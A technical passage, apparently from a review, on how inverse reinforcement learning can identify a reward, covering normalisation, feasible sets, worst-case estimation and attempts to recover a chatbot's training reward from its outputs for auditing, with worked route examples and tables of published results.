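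*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) uses a farming example to show how a convention about one action changes the apparent reward of another. An economist sets the payoff from soybeans to zero and infers the payoff from corn. Suppose soybeans earn 1 more on a field that grew corn the year before, and the discount factor is 0.9. The inferred payoff for corn is then 0.9 higher than corn's actual advantage over soybeans this year, because it includes the discounted gain from next year's better soybeans. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), setting a payoff to zero does not distort the predicted effect of a known addition to a single firm's profits. For other changes, it can reverse the sign of the predicted effect.

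An anchor can also be a factual claim, for example that the true reward for doing nothing is zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) equates the normalised reward with the true one only when the true reward is known to satisfy the normalisation condition. Such a claim needs evidence from outside the demonstrations.

Even a correct anchor can be a poor choice if the demonstrator rarely takes that action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compared its method in simulations with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns mainly from the occasions when the demonstrator takes the anchor action. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4, while the new method's stayed below 0.5. In a test with 20 actions, adding 5,000 trajectories of outcomes without recorded actions, much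 like the travellers' survey, cut the new method's error from 0.443 to 0.210. Both normalisations were true by construction, so these results concern precision and don't show what happens when a normalisation is false.

### Keeping every reward that fits

The observer can also keep the whole feasible set instead of choosing one reward from it. For a strict maximiser, this set contains every reward under which the demonstrator's expected return is the highest possible. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, also define a version for imperfect demonstrators, whose expected return falls short of the highest possible by an amount between known limits L and U.

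They prove that learning the whole set is impractical when there are very many states, even if rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. They instead take one candidate reward at a time and compute how much return the demonstrator gives up under it. The smaller this gap, the more compatible the reward is with the demonstrations, and the observer chooses the largest gap to accept. In the linear case, the amount of exploration their algorithm needs grows with the square of the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of states.

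The soft-optimal traveller's trips give these gaps when all three routes are open:

| Weights on road, grass and mud | Best return | Traveller's average return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1, −3 (true) | −1 | −1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0, −3, −1 (swapped) | −3 | −3.72 | 0.72 |
| 0, 1, 3 (reversed) | 7 | 1.25 | 5.75 |
| 0, −1, −1 (grass and mud merged) | −1 | −1.24 | 0.24 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reversed weights do badly, as they should, but the zero reward gets a perfect score, and shrinking any reward shrinks its gap in proportion. A lower limit L above 0, if the observer can justify one, excludes the zero reward. No such limit separates the merged weights from the true ones, because making them 4 per cent larger gives almost exactly the same gap. The gap measures how much the traveller loses, but not which mistakes cause the loss. Fitting a model of the route probabilities would rule out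 the merged weights, since they make B and C equally attractive.

When several rewards remain possible, the ambiguity doesn't matter if the same action is best under all of them. Otherwise, someone still has to decide which action to take. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) keeps all the explanations of an agent's behaviour and examines which actions they allow in a new situation.

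### Choosing for the worst case

Let L(r, x) be the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose the x whose largest loss over the feasible set of rewards is smallest. That largest loss also measures how inadequate the data are for this decision, whereas the test by Skalse and colleagues determines only whether the data suffice for a given use.

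The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another. It accepts demonstrations that are optimal to within a known tolerance, and error-free comparisons of trajectories or policies.

1. From recorded trajectories, estimate how often each policy visits each state and action, and explore the demonstrators' environments to estimate their transition probabilities.
2. Turn every demonstration and comparison into a constraint on the reward.
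3. Find the smallest and largest difference in return, m and M, that any reward satisfying the constraints allows.
4. Report the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and the greatest possible error, (M − m)/2.

The search in step 3 is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global one. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the true error exceeds the smallest achievable worst-case error by at most ε, and the reported error bound is accurate to within ε. The required number of samples grows with 1/ε². The proof assumes that some reward satisfies every constraint with some margin. This excludes demonstrators with a tolerance of zero, who would have to do better than optimal to leave any margin.

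In their example, a simulated person called Alice assigns values to three kinds of object on a road. Under her true reward, one driving policy is better than another by 0.39. After six demonstrations and comparisons, differences from −0.62 to 1.02 were still possible, so Rob-ReL returned 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have given an error of 1.64. Halving the worst error is useful, but the range includes zero, so the feedback didn't even establish which policy Alice preferred.

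### One question, three answers

Suppose the observer has watched the soft-optimal traveller choose only between A and B. With three kinds of ground in the feature map, the data show that grass is worth 1 less than road, but they give no information about mud. Now A closes and C opens, and the observer wants to know how much better B is than C. The true difference is 4. The observer believes, for other reasons, that mud is no better than road and worth at most 4 less.

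| Approach | How much better B is than C | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise: mud is worth the same as road | −2 | C |
| Keep the feasible set | between −2 and 6 | undecided |
| Prepare for the worst case | 2, with an error of at most 4 | B |

The worst-case approach gets the route right here, but that depends on the assumed limits. If the observer had instead allowed mud to be anywhere from 2 worse to 2 better than road, the range would have been −6 to 2 and the midpoint −2, which favours C. The traveller's trips fit both sets of limits equally well. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, also by Lazzati and Metelli (2025), acknowledges that some limits are unavoidable, because without them the worst loss is infinite, and that it is unclear what bias a particular choice of limits introduces.

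That paper therefore recommends averaging over the feasible set. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by limiting the values of states, v, and the advantages of actions instead of the rewards. For a soft-optimal demonstrator who visits every state, the average reward is then log π(a | s), up to rescaling, because the limits on v are symmetric around zero and the terms with v cancel in the average.

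This average reward is the one that merely restates the policy. A planner who uses it in a new environment tends to repeat the demonstrator's actions, as happened in the paper's simulations on grids where the arrows were reversed. In the trip to the town, it wrongly still favours the inn when γ falls to 0.4. Averaging has the same effect here as a normalisation that sets v to zero.

### What a worst case over weak features leaves out

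The worst-case guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the feasible set. If the feature map can't express the true reward, the set excludes it from the start.

If only A and B were open and the map merges grass and mud, only an off-road weight of −1 fits, with road at 0, so the worst and best cases are the same. The robust method ranks D, with its two mud cells, above B by exactly 1 and reports a possible error of 0, although B is better by 3. With the finer map and mud between 0 and 4 worse than road, D could be anywhere from 5 worse than B to 3 better. The method then chooses B and reports a possible error of 4.

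Relaxing the constraints on the merged map doesn't help. An observer who allows for an imperfect traveller gets a range of off-road weights, but B and C have equal returns under all of them. The estimated difference stays at 0 with no margin of error, although the true difference is 4. The method protects against uncertainty about the weights, but the merged map has no weight for the difference between grass and mud. An observer who suspects such a difference has to include it as a separate feature, even if the data provide no information about it, and accept the wider range that results.

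### Inferring a language model's reward from its outputs

Some researchers treat a trained chatbot's outputs as demonstrations and try to infer the reward that shaped them. This could help audit a chatbot whose training reward isn't available.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a chatbot before and after its training on a reward model. The training maximises reward minus β times a measure of how far the new model has moved from the old one. If it reaches its optimum, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

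R(x, y) = β log(π_new(y | x)/π_old(y | x)) + f(x),

where f(x) can be any function of the prompt. For example, if training raises the probability of a polite answer from 20 to 80 per cent and lowers that of a rude one from 80 to 20 per cent, the polite answer's reward is higher by β log 16, or about 2.8β. Beigi and colleagues avoid computing these probabilities. They train a network to pick out the new model's answer from a set that also contains four answers from the old one, and the network's scores estimate R/β. They prove that these scores are unique up to f(x).

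That uniqueness depends on the assumption that the new model is optimal for some reward in this sense. Such a reward exists for any two models that can produce the same answers. A model trained only to copy recipes would also have one, even though its training used no reward model. Finding a reward that fits is therefore no evidence that the model was trained on it or pursues it.

To test the reconstruction, Beigi and colleagues trained versions of Llama-2-7B on five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on which of two answers was better 84 to 88 per cent of the time. The abstract's figure of 0.89 is the best of the five results. They then trained the old model again, this time on the reconstructed reward, and compared it with alternatives:

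| Model | Divergence from the new model | True reward | Win rate against the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Trained to imitate the new model's answers | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Trained on the reconstructed reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| New model | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

Training on the reconstructed reward recovered about 94 per cent of the gain in true reward. This is better evidence than a correlation, because training tends to exploit errors in a reward. Measured by divergence, though, the retrained model moved only about half the way from the old model to the new one. Direct preference optimisation came closer on every measure without producing a separate reward, so reproducing the behaviour this well does not show that a method has found the right reward.

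In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) focus on difficult pairs of outputs, which a learned reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They trained small language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. For each model family, they collected 20,000 pairs, each with one output from before training and one from after. Their method assumes that the later output is always better, and it requires a larger difference in reward for the difficult pairs.

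They prove that the stricter demand shrinks the set of fitting rewards, and conclude that it reduces ambiguity. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, this mostly removes small rewards. If some weights satisfy all the original demands, a large enough multiple of them satisfies the stricter ones, so the stricter demands rule out no further directions in weight space. On the routes, for example, requiring A to beat B and C by 10 instead of 1 would still allow the swapped weights, multiplied by 5. They note in the appendix that the margin can be rescaled along with the weights.

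The results for one model, Pythia-410M, show the difference between predicting well and recovering the reward. AUC is the probability that the learned reward ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The STARC distance used here removes only differences in scale and level, and ranges from 0 to 2.

| Method | AUC (higher is better) | STARC distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
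| Standard, maximum margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Standard, maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures found with toxicity labels, maximum margin | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failures found with toxicity labels, maximum entropy | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures found without labels, maximum margin | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failures found without labels, maximum entropy | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The best predictor is farther from the true reward than either standard method. The paper's text instead says that the version without labels has the lowest STARC distance, but its table contradicts this. Only the versions that used toxicity labels came closer to the true reward than the standard methods, and those labels are extra information about what the true reward measures. An auditor who doesn't know what a chatbot was trained for wouldn't have these labels.

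The learned rewards were still useful. Models trained on a reward from the new method produced toxic text about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for standard IRL and 4 per cent for the true reward. But many different rewards would reduce toxicity, including ones that penalise harmless slang as well as toxic text.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) reports a probability distribution over reward weights instead of a single estimate, and uses its width to measure how ambiguous the reward is. This is an improvement, but the width depends on the starting assumptions and the features. If the data don't constrain a weight, its distribution keeps the width the researchers chose at the start. Merged features can also make the distribution narrow and wrong, as they did with the estimate of −1.34 for off-road ground.

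So far, the evidence shows that these methods can predict a model's preferences fairly well and produce rewards that are useful for training similar models, but not that they identify the training reward. One informative test would check whether the reward that Beigi and colleagues reconstructed from each of their five models is closer to that model's training reward than to the other four. Reward models often favour the same helpful, harmless answers, so a correlation of 0.87 with the right training reward is weak evidence of identification if the correlations with the wrong ones are 0.85. A harder test would use two training rewards that agree on most prompts but differ on one topic, and check whether the method finds the difference without being given the topic.
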